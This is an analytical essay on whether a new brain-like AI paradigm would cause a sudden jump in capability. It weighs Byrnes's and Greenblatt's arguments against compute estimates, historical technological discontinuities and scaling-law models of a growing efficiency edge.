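Greenblatt's 2025 reply to *Foom & Doom 1* applies Christiano's reasoning to this kind of method. Byrnes expects the next paradigm to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a single training run. Greenblatt expects people to build a weaker form first, before they find the most efficient version of its algorithms. They may combine that weaker form with language models, and the hybrid would compete with ordinary language models on the existing trend.

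His other main point is that inefficient early versions need a lot of compute. He gives the example of an AI that matches the best human experts but needs a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. A rough estimate for that lifetime, from the same discussion, is 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the early AI would need about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a little less than the Grok 4 training run, and only the largest developers could train it. Versions that need far less compute would follow as researchers improved the algorithms. Recent software progress seems most likely to have been threefold to sixfold a year, and at that rate a thousandfold improvement takes about four to six years.

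Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card, someone will use a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research. Such a system would speed up the remaining work, so the gap could be much shorter than four to six years. He also says the order of events depends on whether scaling up a method is easier than improving its algorithms.

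The cost of large training runs could change that order. The same discussion includes an estimate of roughly $200,000 for 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so a run a thousand times as large would cost about $200 million. A developer might spend that on an unproven method if smaller runs had produced steady gains. If they had not, the method would probably stay with small teams until it had become much more efficient, and the first impressive version might be cheap after all. Greenblatt's argument is therefore most convincing for a method that produces visible gains at every scale.

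Byrnes doubts that the new method would stall at an intermediate stage. He thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, and that whoever finds it will need little further research. Greenblatt answers that language models have a simple core too. He thinks a thirty-page guide could explain it, yet developers needed many years of research to get from that core to current systems. He also thinks the brain looks far more complicated than a language model.

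Another participant in the discussion supported Greenblatt with an argument from evolution. Natural selection can only keep changes that help straight away. If the brain's way of learning consists of, say, twenty innovations, each must have been useful when it appeared, and people who rediscover them should get useful AI long before they have all twenty. The participant acknowledged that one of the twenty might still account for most of the benefit.

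The comparison also has a flaw, which a further comment illustrated with the steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that worked, but someone who copied a modern engine piece by piece, in an arbitrary order, might have nothing that ran until the last piece was in place. Researchers who copy the brain could face the same problem. If they instead improved a simple learning method that already works, they would have a working system throughout, and this is how developers have made most of their progress with language models.

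The last disagreement is about hybrids. Greenblatt thinks developers could give almost any new learning method a head start by training it to imitate human text, as they do with language models. This would make the new method useful earlier, while it was still weak. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder the new method, just as a person who reflexively repeated what others said would understand less than one who stopped to ask what they meant. He also argues that a hybrid no better than a language model wouldn't affect his forecast, because he is predicting what happens after the new paradigm first does something that language models can't.

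Byrnes offered Go as an analogy, comparing today's language models to the older Go programs and the new paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that this analogy favours the gradual view, because the older programs were not much worse than good human players. If AI followed the same pattern, language models would automate a large part of human work before the new paradigm arrived, and the new paradigm would then take a year or two and vast amounts of compute to beat the best humans. That change would be rapid, but far from a small team suddenly succeeding with few resources.

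### Greenblatt's odds

Greenblatt estimates about a 10% chance of a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research, and about a 20% chance before AI becomes vastly superhuman. Both figures include sudden large improvements in existing methods as well as new paradigms, so his odds for a new paradigm alone must be lower. He thinks such a jump becomes more likely as compute becomes more plentiful, more people do AI research, and AI systems take over more of the work. He also says people in AI safety somewhat underrate the possibility.

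Greenblatt gives only about a 3% chance to a version of Byrnes's scenario in which a small team goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in less than two weeks, with less computing power than 32 H100s, a type of high-end AI chip. The team must do this before any larger, better-funded group has built powerful AI. He also assumes that other developers aren't deliberately holding back for a long period, for instance because of regulation. He says he would give a slightly higher number in a formal forecast, out of respect for people who find the scenario more likely.

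This event would require an extreme efficiency edge. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 32 of them can perform at most 4 × 10²² in two weeks, about 1/13,000 of the compute used to train Grok 4. If the whole leap took place in one such run, and the incumbents' effective compute were growing 15-fold a year, even a two-year jump would need an efficiency edge of almost 3 million times. A team that already had a half-trained system would need a somewhat smaller edge.

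Part of Greenblatt's confidence comes from how much companies have invested in AI. A gradual transition implies heavy investment and growing economic effects before the most powerful systems arrive, and he says that Yudkowsky, at least, predicted no such early effects. He counts the investment as evidence of about two to one for the gradual view, so someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give the sudden one a probability of about one third. But this evidence comes entirely from language models, so a person who always expected them to improve gradually, and the next paradigm to arrive suddenly, has little reason to change their mind.

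His odds don't depend on language models leading to superintelligence. If AI reaches human level before 2035, he thinks there is about a 65% chance that language models and close relatives were the main route, and perhaps a 30% chance that they will be the basis of superintelligence. These estimates are tentative. Even if a new paradigm takes over, he expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, mainly because he thinks compute drives progress and poor versions of technologies come before good ones.

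### What happens if language models stop improving

Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026) argues that if language models stalled, progress would later resume at about its old level and speed. In his view, the leading developers won't risk money on other methods while bigger language models keep giving better results. Once those models hit a limit, he expects developers to spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already have on hand. When one works, scaling will continue from where it left off.

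Alexander also argues that the wait for a new paradigm could be short. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the last comparable advance came *a* years ago, the chance of still having no successor after another *t* years is *a* / (*a* + *t*). The Transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the rule gives a one-in-four chance of an equally important advance within three years and an even chance within nine. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches one in four after about five years.

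He also expects the new method to develop quickly. Developers spent most of the five years between the Transformer and ChatGPT scaling up, and the data centres needed for that now exist.

Such an overhang would also make a jump easier, since it could bring a method's whole edge to the frontier at once. The essay gives no direct reason why the edge should be small, but there is a possible one. If developers have many alternatives of widely varying quality, the first one to beat the old method will probably beat it by a little. With only two or three serious candidates, the gap could be much larger.

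Alexander's account also conflicts with Christiano's. Christiano expects developers to adopt a method as soon as it is slightly better, while Alexander expects them to neglect the alternatives until language models fall short. A neglected method can build up a large edge before anyone uses it at scale. If academics and small companies improve it in the meantime, the incumbents may find it already far ahead at equal compute, but if nobody does, it will probably still be immature when they turn to it.

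If progress stalled for two years and a new method then made up the lost ground in one step, AI Impacts would count no discontinuity, but people who had based their plans on the stall would still see two years of progress at once. Astral Codex Ten expects a stall to last only months, which would keep any rebound small.

### What happened with earlier technologies

AI Impacts studied past technologies to find out how often sudden jumps occur. It looked for inventions with a reputation for being abrupt, then chose performance measures for which it could find data, which gave 38 trends in 21 areas. Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress, and 15 contained one worth more than a hundred years. Many of these jumps stood out only against sparse or erratic data. Ten events produced a jump of more than a hundred years against a clear earlier trend,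 and they affected 12 of the 38 trends, or 32%.

Nuclear weapons are the largest clear case of a sudden jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that explosives took about a thousand years to go from half the power of TNT, by weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. This measure is comparable to an efficiency edge because it gives the weight of TNT needed to do the same job. Nuclear weapons therefore had an edge of about 2,250 over the best earlier explosive.

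Grace lists several features that may explain the jump. Physicists had only recently discovered nuclear fission, which releases far more energy per unit of mass than chemical reactions do. By the time they understood that a bomb was possible, it was already worth building at enormous expense, and the United States spent about $23 billion on it in 2018 dollars. A chain reaction also needs a minimum amount of material, so a much smaller bomb of the same type would not explode.

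Some of these features could recur in AI, since the big developers already have the money and computers to exploit a late discovery at once. But the physicists also had a theory that let them calculate in advance roughly what a bomb would do. The steam engine, by contrast, came before its theory. Thomas Savery built a commercial engine in 1698, and engineers improved the design by trial and error for more than a century before Sadi Carnot published the theory of its efficiency in 1824. AI research has also advanced mostly by trial and error so far. A precise theory of learning, or a detailed understanding of the brain, would let researchers calculate in advance roughly what a new method would do, as the physicists did.

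Superconductors are a harder case for Christiano, because a weaker version did come first and a large jump still followed. These materials carry electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Until 1986, the highest temperature at which any known material did this had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and the accepted theory seemed to rule out anything much above 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at around that limit, which gave a year's warning that something new had arrived. A year later a related material worked at over 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. AI Impacts found that the record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, so the jump also began a faster trend.

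The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump when it crosses a threshold. The flight took 16 hours, about a quarter of the time the fastest liners needed, and put the speed record for crossing the ocean 351 years ahead of its trend. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but they could not affect the transatlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles. Grace estimates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had been able to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. The first intercontinental missiles also produced a jump by crossing a similar threshold, and she thinks that someone who had followed the separate trends could have predicted that jump.

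A new AI paradigm might face a threshold like this if it had to master language before it could do any valuable work. Its ability to do paid work could then jump even though its underlying performance had risen steadily. Whether this surprised people would depend on whether they had been following that performance.

### From past jumps to a base rate for AI

Jumps equal to a century of progress were possible in these trends partly because the trends were so slow. For seven of the ten events, the table shows how long the same multiple would take at 15-fold growth a year, a low central figure for growth in the incumbents' effective compute. The multiples come from Grace's figures, assuming a short message of about 25 words for the telegraph, and the years of progress come from AI Impacts.

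| Event | Approximate change | Years of progress at the old rate | Time for the same multiple at 15-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser (height) | 5 times | More than 1,000 | 7 months |
| *Great Eastern* (ship weight) | 5 times | 400 | 7 months |
| First transatlantic telegraph (speed of a short message) | 40 times | 2,085 | 16 months |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight (speed) | 4 times | 351 | 6 months |
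| Nuclear weapons (power for a given weight) | 2,250 times | 7,000 | 2.9 years |
| First intercontinental missiles (speed) | 35 times | 500 | 16 months |
| 1987 superconductor (temperature) | 3 times | 140 | 5 months |

Only nuclear weapons would count as a two-year jump. Most of the others changed their field by a factor that AI developers achieve in well under a year and a half. On this reading, history strongly favours the gradual view, because a new method has to be almost as exceptional as the atomic bomb to stand out against such a fast trend.

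But the comparison probably makes jumps look too rare. Most of these multiples measure results, whereas an efficiency edge measures how many times more resources the old method would need to get the same result. Going four times as fast may take far more than four times the resources. No amount of coal would have got a liner across the Atlantic in 16 hours, so the aeroplane's edge was infinite when measured by inputs. The historical frequencies in the table are therefore not a reliable guide to AI on their own.

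However, the researchers looked for abrupt inventions, and AI Impacts (2019) says this probably skewed the sample heavily towards large jumps. The group therefore treats its 32% as a loose upper limit for similar technologies.

*A prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this problem by choosing 50 technologies without first looking for jumps. It judged that 12 of them had plausibly had a big jump. If closer study confirmed a third of those, 4 of the 50, or 8%, would have had a jump that AI Impacts would call large and clear, and the post suggests that even this may be too high. These judgements were quick. One of the 12 is the modern type of transistor, which was at first slower and less reliable than its rivals. The cost of computing fell at practically the same rate before and after its invention.

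These percentages also cover the whole history of a technology, whereas the question about AI concerns the next several years. AI Impacts found about one large, clear jump per thousand years in the average trend, or 1% per decade. That rate is surely too low for AI, because it includes long ancient periods in which very little happened. Of new records, 1.4% were large, clear jumps, so a series of ten records would have about a 13% chance of containing one. The rate per record may not apply to AI either, because AI developers set records very often and mostly by small margins.

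This evidence suggests a base rate of about 1% to 10% for a dramatic jump in a technology picked without hindsight. Greenblatt's estimate of 10% before automated research is at the top of that range, and his 20% overall is above it. Both are defensible because his two-year threshold is far lower than a century, and compute and research effort have grown much faster in AI than in most of the fields in the study. The historical record gives little support for thinking a jump is more likely than not, so that view would need specific evidence about the new method.

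### Inventions that could have come earlier

Christiano's argument implies that people rarely leave a valuable idea unused for long. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that people could have made years earlier, but he lists a few exceptions: wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

Wheeled suitcases and baseball bats show that simple improvements can go unnoticed for decades. But few people were looking for those improvements, and no company stood to gain hundreds of billions of dollars from them. These examples are also evidence of how late an invention can arrive, not of how large its effect will be. A late invention causes a large jump only if it is very good when it first appears, or if people immediately use it on a large scale.

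Bitcoin is a better example, because anyone who invented a workable digital currency could expect to profit from it. Yudkowsky used it against Christiano in 2021, asking where the earlier paper was that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and led to a currency with a tenth of the transactions. Apparently there was no such paper. But even if the idea came from nowhere, Bitcoin itself was the weak first version, and its impact grew gradually and in public. Hardly anyone used it in its first year, and it took many more years to become important.

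Of everything on Byrnes's list, nuclear chain reactions had the largest effect. He accepts that nobody could have produced them much earlier, because the physics was missing, but he argues that AI may be in the same position today, with the next paradigm held back by some missing piece of understanding. He makes a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved mathematics problem with a $1 million prize. The fact that it has gone unsolved for so long does not prove that the solution is complicated, since many proofs look simple once someone has found them.

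This is a good answer to the claim that someone would already have found a better paradigm. It doesn't show that the first version of such a paradigm will be far ahead of the frontier, and Christiano's argument requires only that it won't be. Byrnes relies more on the example of the human brain than on any of these inventions, because the brain is a learning system that already works and that nobody yet knows how to copy.

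## The case that a better method would cause a sharp jump

An ordinary person can learn a language, a trade and some mathematics from a few decades of experience, with a brain whose basic design has hardly changed since people were hunter-gatherers. Byrnes concludes from this in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is a far better learning method than those AI uses today, and that a small group could quickly take it from obscurity to superintelligence, by which he means AI that works things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field.

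### What the brain shows

Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as more or less one learning algorithm that begins with random connections. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He thinks the algorithm is fairly simple because the small genome has to hold the instructions for building a brain, and because the same design works for problems that never came up on the African savannah, such as building rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and none has led to a simulation with any practical use.

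Byrnes expects the next paradigm to be extremely general. When developers want a language model to do a new kind of job, they often collect examples or build a training environment for it, and many researchers expect AI systems to take over that work. Byrnes thinks the next paradigm won't need that work at all. A person who sits down at an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at using it within hours, without anyone running a research project first.

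The brain proves that such learning is physically possible, but it is less clear whether the brain works very differently from a language model. One critic in the post's discussion pointed to several newer network designs, including Mamba and RWKV, that differ from the Transformer but perform about as well. The critic concluded that most gains come from scale and that deep learning may already have found much of what the cortex does. Another reader replied that the designs may share a limit because they share an approach. This is a good reply, since developers train all these networks to predict the same kind of text.

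Jacob Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* objects more broadly that a radically better design would have to be rare and very hard to find. Nervous systems have been evolving for about half a billion years, and distant branches of the animal kingdom have reached similar solutions, which Cannell argues AI researchers have since rediscovered. This is a good argument against a method that greatly outperforms the brain. But Byrnes's case needs only a method about as good as the brain, so it depends on how far language models fall short of that.

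### A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute

Byrnes's guess of a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP. Grok 4's training run, the largest for which Epoch AI had published an estimate by September 2025, used 25,000 times as much.

Byrnes also puts the requirement at about one gaming graphics card, which fits the figure of 2 × 10²² operations only loosely. The discussion of Byrnes's earlier post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), gives the speed of one such card, the RTX 4090, as 8.3 × 10¹³ operations a second. At that speed, 2 × 10²² operations would take more than seven years. A commenter on the post says the card can reach up to 10¹⁵ operations a second on the kind of arithmetic that suits it best, which would cut the time to about eight months.

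In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use at least ten H100s and finish training in perhaps a couple of weeks. At full speed, ten of these chips would need a little over three weeks for 2 × 10²² operations, so this version of the estimate is roughly consistent. However, the 2023 post gave a 75% chance that one gaming card could *run* a human-level system, after a few years of work on its efficiency. Training such a system on one card is a much stronger claim, which Byrnes doesn't defend in *Foom & Doom 1*.

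The factor of 1,000 compares the training budgets of two systems of unequal ability, so it isn't yet an efficiency edge. The edge could be far below 1,000 on a test of general knowledge, because Byrnes expects the system to finish training good at finding things out but without knowing everything. It might need a day to read up on cryptocurrency before answering a question about it, but it would then understand the subject better than any human expert.

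Byrnes's scenario requires much more than a thousandfold edge. A training run of 2 × 10²² FLOP uses 1/25,000 of Grok 4's training compute, so the new method needs an edge of 25,000 just to match a language model of that size. If the incumbents' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, an immediate two-year jump would take an edge of more than 5 million, and he expects a much bigger jump than that. His scenario depends on the belief that language models can't reach the new system's level with any amount of compute. If they can, a new method with a thousandfold edge and such a small budget would still be well behind them.

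### How much compute a human lifetime takes

We can check Byrnes's estimate against the brain. The usual method is to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match a brain, then multiply by the number of seconds a person spends learning, which is about a billion for thirty years.

In his 2023 post, Byrnes estimates that the brain sends 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ signals a second across synapses, the junctions between nerve cells. He regards 10¹⁴ operations a second as a very conservative upper limit on what human-level AI would need. Joe Carlsmith, who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2020, thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, though his range was very wide. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, 30 years takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used about this figure as the starting point for the "lifetime anchor" in her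 2020 forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. Greenblatt's rough figure is 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Cannell gets a much higher range, 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. He accepts that the brain sends about 10¹⁴ signals a second, but thinks each signal may be worth as much as a hundred operations on a chip, because most synapses are silent at any moment and graphics chips work best on full blocks of numbers. He also allows for the time chips spend fetching data from memory.

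The table divides Grok 4's training compute by each estimate. The last column converts that ratio into years of progress, assuming that the new method uses as much compute as the incumbents and keeps the same edge at every scale, and that the incumbents' effective compute grows 15-fold a year.

| Estimate | Compute for human-level learning (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute divided by this | Worth in years of progress |
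|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess for the next paradigm | 2 × 10²² | 25,000 | 3.7 |
| Byrnes's upper limit for the brain, over 30 years | 10²³ | 5,000 | 3.1 |
| Greenblatt | 3 × 10²³ | about 1,700 | 2.7 |
| Carlsmith's central figure, over 30 years | 10²⁴ | 500 | 2.3 |
| Cannell, low end | 10²⁴ | 500 | 2.3 |
| Cannell, high end | 10²⁶ | 5 | 0.6 |

If a new method learns exactly as efficiently as a brain, the third column gives the largest edge it could have on any task that a language model of Grok 4's size does as well as a trained adult. The edge would be smaller if a smaller language model could do the task equally well. It could be much larger on tasks that no language model can do yet, and the table gives no upper limit for those tasks. A method more efficient than the brain could also exceed these figures.

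On most of these estimates, a brain-like method would be worth two to four years of progress at full scale. That exceeds Greenblatt's threshold for a jump, but not by much. At the high end of Cannell's range, the method would bring the frontier forward by only about seven months.

Much of the disagreement is about how well a brain-like algorithm would run on existing chips. Byrnes expects researchers to make it run efficiently while their systems are still primitive, because nobody wants to wait a year for a training run that a few months of work could speed up. Cannell points out that chip designers increasingly build for current AI methods, which would put an unfamiliar algorithm at a disadvantage. A method could therefore need far fewer operations than a language model but save much less time or money than that reduction suggests.

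Lifetime estimates also leave out the work evolution did before birth. One participant in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* asked why AI should need only a lifetime's worth of compute, when evolution used vastly more data to design the brain. Greenblatt gives some weight to both comparisons but less to evolution, which he considers extremely inefficient. Evolution's work matters to the size of the edge only if every new system has to repeat it. If researchers find a good design once, they can reuse it, so the search affects when the new paradigm arrives, not how efficiently it learns.

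### Why there might be no useful early version

Even a method with a 25,000-fold efficiency edge could reach the frontier gradually if developers adopted weak versions of it first. Byrnes thinks this won't happen, because a brain-like system would be almost useless until it was nearly finished.

Language models get their abilities mainly by imitation. If a phrase often follows a certain context in the training text, the model becomes more likely to produce it there. This makes the model useful early, because the text already contains the results of human thought. Byrnes thinks it also limits the model to roughly what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work towards human understanding from scratch. He points out that children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one, as deaf children in Nicaragua did, whereas a language model that had never seen grammatical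 text wouldn't produce any.

The new method would also have to compete with language models for attention. Byrnes compares its early position to that of probabilistic programming today, which most of the field ignores although it has some enthusiasts and a few commercial uses. To attract major funding, the new method would have to do something valuable that language models can't. Byrnes can't think of an obstacle that would stop the method between that point and superintelligence. He expects the first system that passes human level to keep improving with little extra work, as self-taught Go programs did.

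He estimates that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate the first impressive system from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a forecast built around language models, puts that gap at millions of person-years. He expects the change to take two years at most, and 15 researchers working for two years would supply 30 person-years, which a small company could easily afford.

He doubts that the developers would release anything along the way. With such low computing costs, they wouldn't need early revenue, and engineers could achieve more by improving the system than by turning it into a product. Some might also hold back for safety reasons. Outsiders would then see all the progress at once.

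Better language models strengthen this argument because they leave fewer tasks on which a weak rival could beat them, so a new method might have to be very good before anyone noticed it. But they also weaken the argument by raising the state of the art, which makes the jump smaller on every measure where they do well. The jump would be largest on abilities that language models never acquire.

Byrnes also responds to people who expect a few intermediate stages, such as a couple of years with AI at the level of a mediocre person and then a couple more at the level of a genius. He argues that at least one of the steps would still be big enough to overwhelm everything that came before it. This holds only if the steps together cover a very large distance. If that distance equaled ten years of progress, each of five equal steps would be a jump of two years of progress, and each of twenty would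 be a jump of six months.

### Computers waiting for better software

How sudden a breakthrough is may also depend on how much computing power already exists when it comes. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined a common argument that cheap hardware as powerful as the brain would arrive within a few decades and that human-level software would follow within about twenty years. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) explained their conclusion that an early AI takeoff, if one happens, would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

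The first human-level AI will need the best computers in the world if its software comes early, and progress will then have to wait for more of them. But if the software comes late, suitable computers will already be cheap and common. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011) reproduces a version of this argument by the investor Jaan Tallinn, who expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, with all the computers on the internet within its reach. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) adds that there would probably be a large number of powerful AIs as soon as there was one.

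If the Grok 4 training run had lasted 100 days, it would have used an average of roughly 6 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ operations a second for each AI, the same computers could run almost 600,000 human-level AIs. If each needs 10¹⁶, as Cannell's figures suggest, they could run about 6,000. Even 6,000 AIs would be enough to form a large research organisation, and they could work without sleeping.

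Demand for language models has largely created this overhang, but it also keeps the computers in use. When GPT-4 was still among the largest models, Cannell guessed that only about a tenth of the world's high-end graphics chips were available to rent at any one time. A small team would therefore have much more trouble expanding suddenly than a large developer that could move its own computers to the new method.

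An argument similar to the overhang one applies to abilities. Computers are already superhuman in some ways, so the first AI that could do everything a person can might be far better than a person at much of it from the start. Byrnes argues for this on the grounds that developers could give the system more artificial neurons than a brain has, run it faster, copy it, and merge what the copies had learned. Another version adds the enormous knowledge and working memory of language models.

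That addition fits a language model with one missing ability better than it fits Byrnes's scenario. He expects the new system to begin with random connections, so it would not start with the knowledge in language models, though it could read very quickly. He also doubts that mixing in imitation would help, so he can't count on language models to give the system a head start. Speed and copying don't depend on that head start, so they are the safer part of the argument.

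### Whether evolution's steps rule out a leap

A critic in the discussion of *Foom & Doom 1* argues that every evolutionary step towards the brain had to be useful, so partial copies of the brain should be useful too. The critic suggests that an AI with only some of the brain's innovations might be extremely expensive to run, or about as capable as an unskilled worker.

Byrnes accepts that partial versions would do something, but replies that they would do nothing language models can't already do. An animal benefits from an improvement that helps it find food, but a developer can't do much with a program that learns like a lizard. So the brain could have evolved gradually even if the new paradigm advances the frontier suddenly.

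Another commenter suggests that a rat's brain may already contain all the important ideas behind human intelligence. Evolution still had to grow a much larger brain, supply it with oxygen and protect it from cancer, whereas a researcher could enlarge a program by changing one number and buying more chips. A human brain has roughly 400 times as many nerve cells as a rat's, and a large developer could scale up by that much in one or two steps. If this is right, the warning before the jump would be a program as clever as a rat. Specialists might understand its significance, but it wouldn't advance the frontier of AI capability.

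The evolutionary objection weakens the idea that nothing would work until researchers had the whole algorithm, but it doesn't show that partial versions could compete with language models. To show that, critics need an early version that does better at something people will pay for. Robotics is a plausible candidate, because animals that can't talk still move much better than most robots, and Byrnes himself says an early form might be making money there. A profitable robotics business would attract investment and attention before the system mastered language, which would make progress easier to anticipate.

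### What could slow the last stage

Christiano's view of gradual progress suggests another objection. If speed, size and copying are easy ways to make AI more capable, developers should use them before AI reaches human level, to make up for whatever it still does badly. Human-level AI would then already depend on these advantages, so they couldn't produce a leap afterwards.

Byrnes replies that this can't be true of every ingredient. He argues that slow progress would require an unusual obstacle, one that lets the new method do impressive work but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research. He says he can't see what it would be. If researchers did get stuck, he thinks that roughly 100,000 neuroscience papers would help them, because details that mean little now would make sense once someone understood the main idea.

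Greenblatt's candidate is inefficiency, because he expects the first human-level version to need far more compute than a brain and closing that gap to take time. In a July 2026 addition to the post, Byrnes says that the long series of efficiency gains in language models came largely from their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, a dependence that a brain-like method wouldn't share.

The fact that nobody can name the obstacle in advance proves little. Researchers usually discover what is holding a new technology back by trying to improve it, and Byrnes is talking about a technology that doesn't exist. His reply rebuts the claim that the final stage *must* be slow. But to show that it would take less than two years, he would need evidence about how many improvements a brain-like method requires after it first works. The brain isn't evidence of that, because it shows only what the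 finished method can do.

Byrnes thinks deliberate caution could spread the change over some extra months, but not years. For that delay, the leading group would have to keep the algorithm secret, be well ahead of everyone else, and choose to use its lead for testing. Secrecy would matter most if, as he estimates, tens of thousands of groups and individuals would have enough compute to train such a system once they knew how.

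### Whether language models get there first

All of this assumes that language models don't reach superintelligence before a new paradigm is ready. Byrnes is confident they never will, but he doesn't argue for this in *Foom & Doom 1* and says only that we will probably find out soon.

Language models have improved a great deal since he wrote that in June 2025. METR, which measures AI systems by how long their tasks take skilled people, added Claude Mythos Preview to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026. The model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, which is as far as METR can reliably measure. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made the ratings. In October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*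 presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check.

None of these systems is yet an independent researcher. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' results. Anthropic's 26% refers to work done under human supervision.

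Byrnes said in early 2026 that language models could do more than he would have guessed, but he still doubts that they can build up new knowledge over many years. Millions of people sealed off from the outside world for thousands of years would invent science and technology. He thinks language models in the same position would not, because what they learn in use stays in their context window, the limited text they can consult at once, and doesn't change the underlying model.

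If he is right, a sudden jump in original, long-term work would still be possible even after language models could do a large share of today's jobs. The recent results in mathematics are some evidence against his view, because they show that a model can produce new knowledge. They are weaker evidence about whether models can build on their own discoveries for years.

Language models might also discover the new paradigm themselves. Byrnes expects them to be useful research tools, much like earlier software, but says it hardly matters who makes the discovery, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. It does matter for the size of the jump, because if language models have already sped up progress on existing methods, a given efficiency edge puts the new method ahead by less time.

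Byrnes thinks the new paradigm is probably 5 to 25 years away as of 2025. The longer it takes to arrive, the more spare computing power is likely to be available, which would favour a sharp jump for the reason Shulman and Sandberg gave. But if language models keep improving in the meantime, the new paradigm's advantage over them will be smaller.

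## Whether the advantage grows with the amount of compute

If a new method arrives late, language models will be better by then, but training runs will also be larger, and the method's efficiency edge may be bigger on larger runs. The formulas for converting an edge into years assume that the edge is the same at every scale. If it isn't, an estimate from a small experiment can be wrong by a factor of hundreds for training runs at the frontier.

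### How an edge can grow

Let *C* be the compute that a developer spends on the new method, and *C\** the amount at which the new and old methods perform equally well. A simple formula for a growing edge is:

> *k*(*C*) = (*C* / *C\**)^*d*

The exponent *d* sets how fast the edge grows. If *d* is 0.3, the edge doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. Suppose the two methods tie at 10²⁰ FLOP, so a test at only that scale would find no edge. The new method is then half as efficient as the old one at 10¹⁹, eight times as efficient at 10²³ and 63 times as efficient at 10²⁶.

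The formula follows from the scaling laws that describe language models. As compute grows, a model's prediction error falls towards a floor, and the part above the floor shrinks as a power of compute. If that power is *a* for the old method and *b* for the new one, then *d* = *b*/*a* − 1. If the powers are equal, *d* is zero and the edge is constant. Small differences between the powers matter a lot. For example, *d* is almost 0.3 if the power is 0.07 for the old method and 0.09 for the new one.

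Whether such a method causes a bend or a jump depends on when developers adopt it. If they adopt it at *C\**, they gain nothing immediately, but each further tenfold increase in compute is worth 1 + *d* tenfolds at the old method's efficiency. If training runs grow fivefold a year and *d* is 0.3, the incumbents' usual progress rises from 1.2 to 1.4 tenfolds a year, a bend that would be hard to see. If developers find the method when their runs have reached *C*, the frontier jumps by *d* × log₁₀(*C*/*C\**) tenfolds. In the example, a discovery at 10²⁶ FLOP brings 1.8 tenfolds at once, or a year and a half of progress at the usual rate.

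That calculation assumes the discoverer can train at full scale straight away, as an incumbent with an overhang of computers could. A small newcomer is worse off than the constant-edge formulas imply, because its edge is smaller at its own scale. With a hundredth of the incumbents' compute, its edge would be 16 instead of 63, and its first system would have about a sixth of their effective compute.

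### The Transformer against the LSTM

Before the Transformer, the leading networks for text were LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). An LSTM processes a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries forward a running summary. A Transformer can use every earlier token in the passage directly.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one improvement at a time with its older equivalent, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. The largest saving, a factor of 1.87, came from moving normalisation, the step that keeps signals in the network at a steady size, to an earlier point in each layer. A better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts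 the network during training, saved a factor of 1.67. Several other changes saved much less.

The gains also overlapped. Four of the changes would have given a 3.55-fold gain if their separate effects had multiplied, but together they gave only 1.33-fold. Everything the researchers tested, including the move from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a total gain of less than tenfold at this scale. Improvements they hadn't tested contributed a further factor of less than ten, based on estimates from other papers. That left a factor of more than 200 unexplained.

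To look for gains that grow with scale, they then trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar size on the same web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each design. The final runs took three days on eight V100s, which are older AI chips. The error above the floor fell in proportion to compute to the power −0.067 for LSTMs, −0.089 for a 2017-style Transformer and −0.093 for a modern one. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers therefore made the error fall faster as compute grew, while years of later refinements to the Transformer hardly changed the rate.

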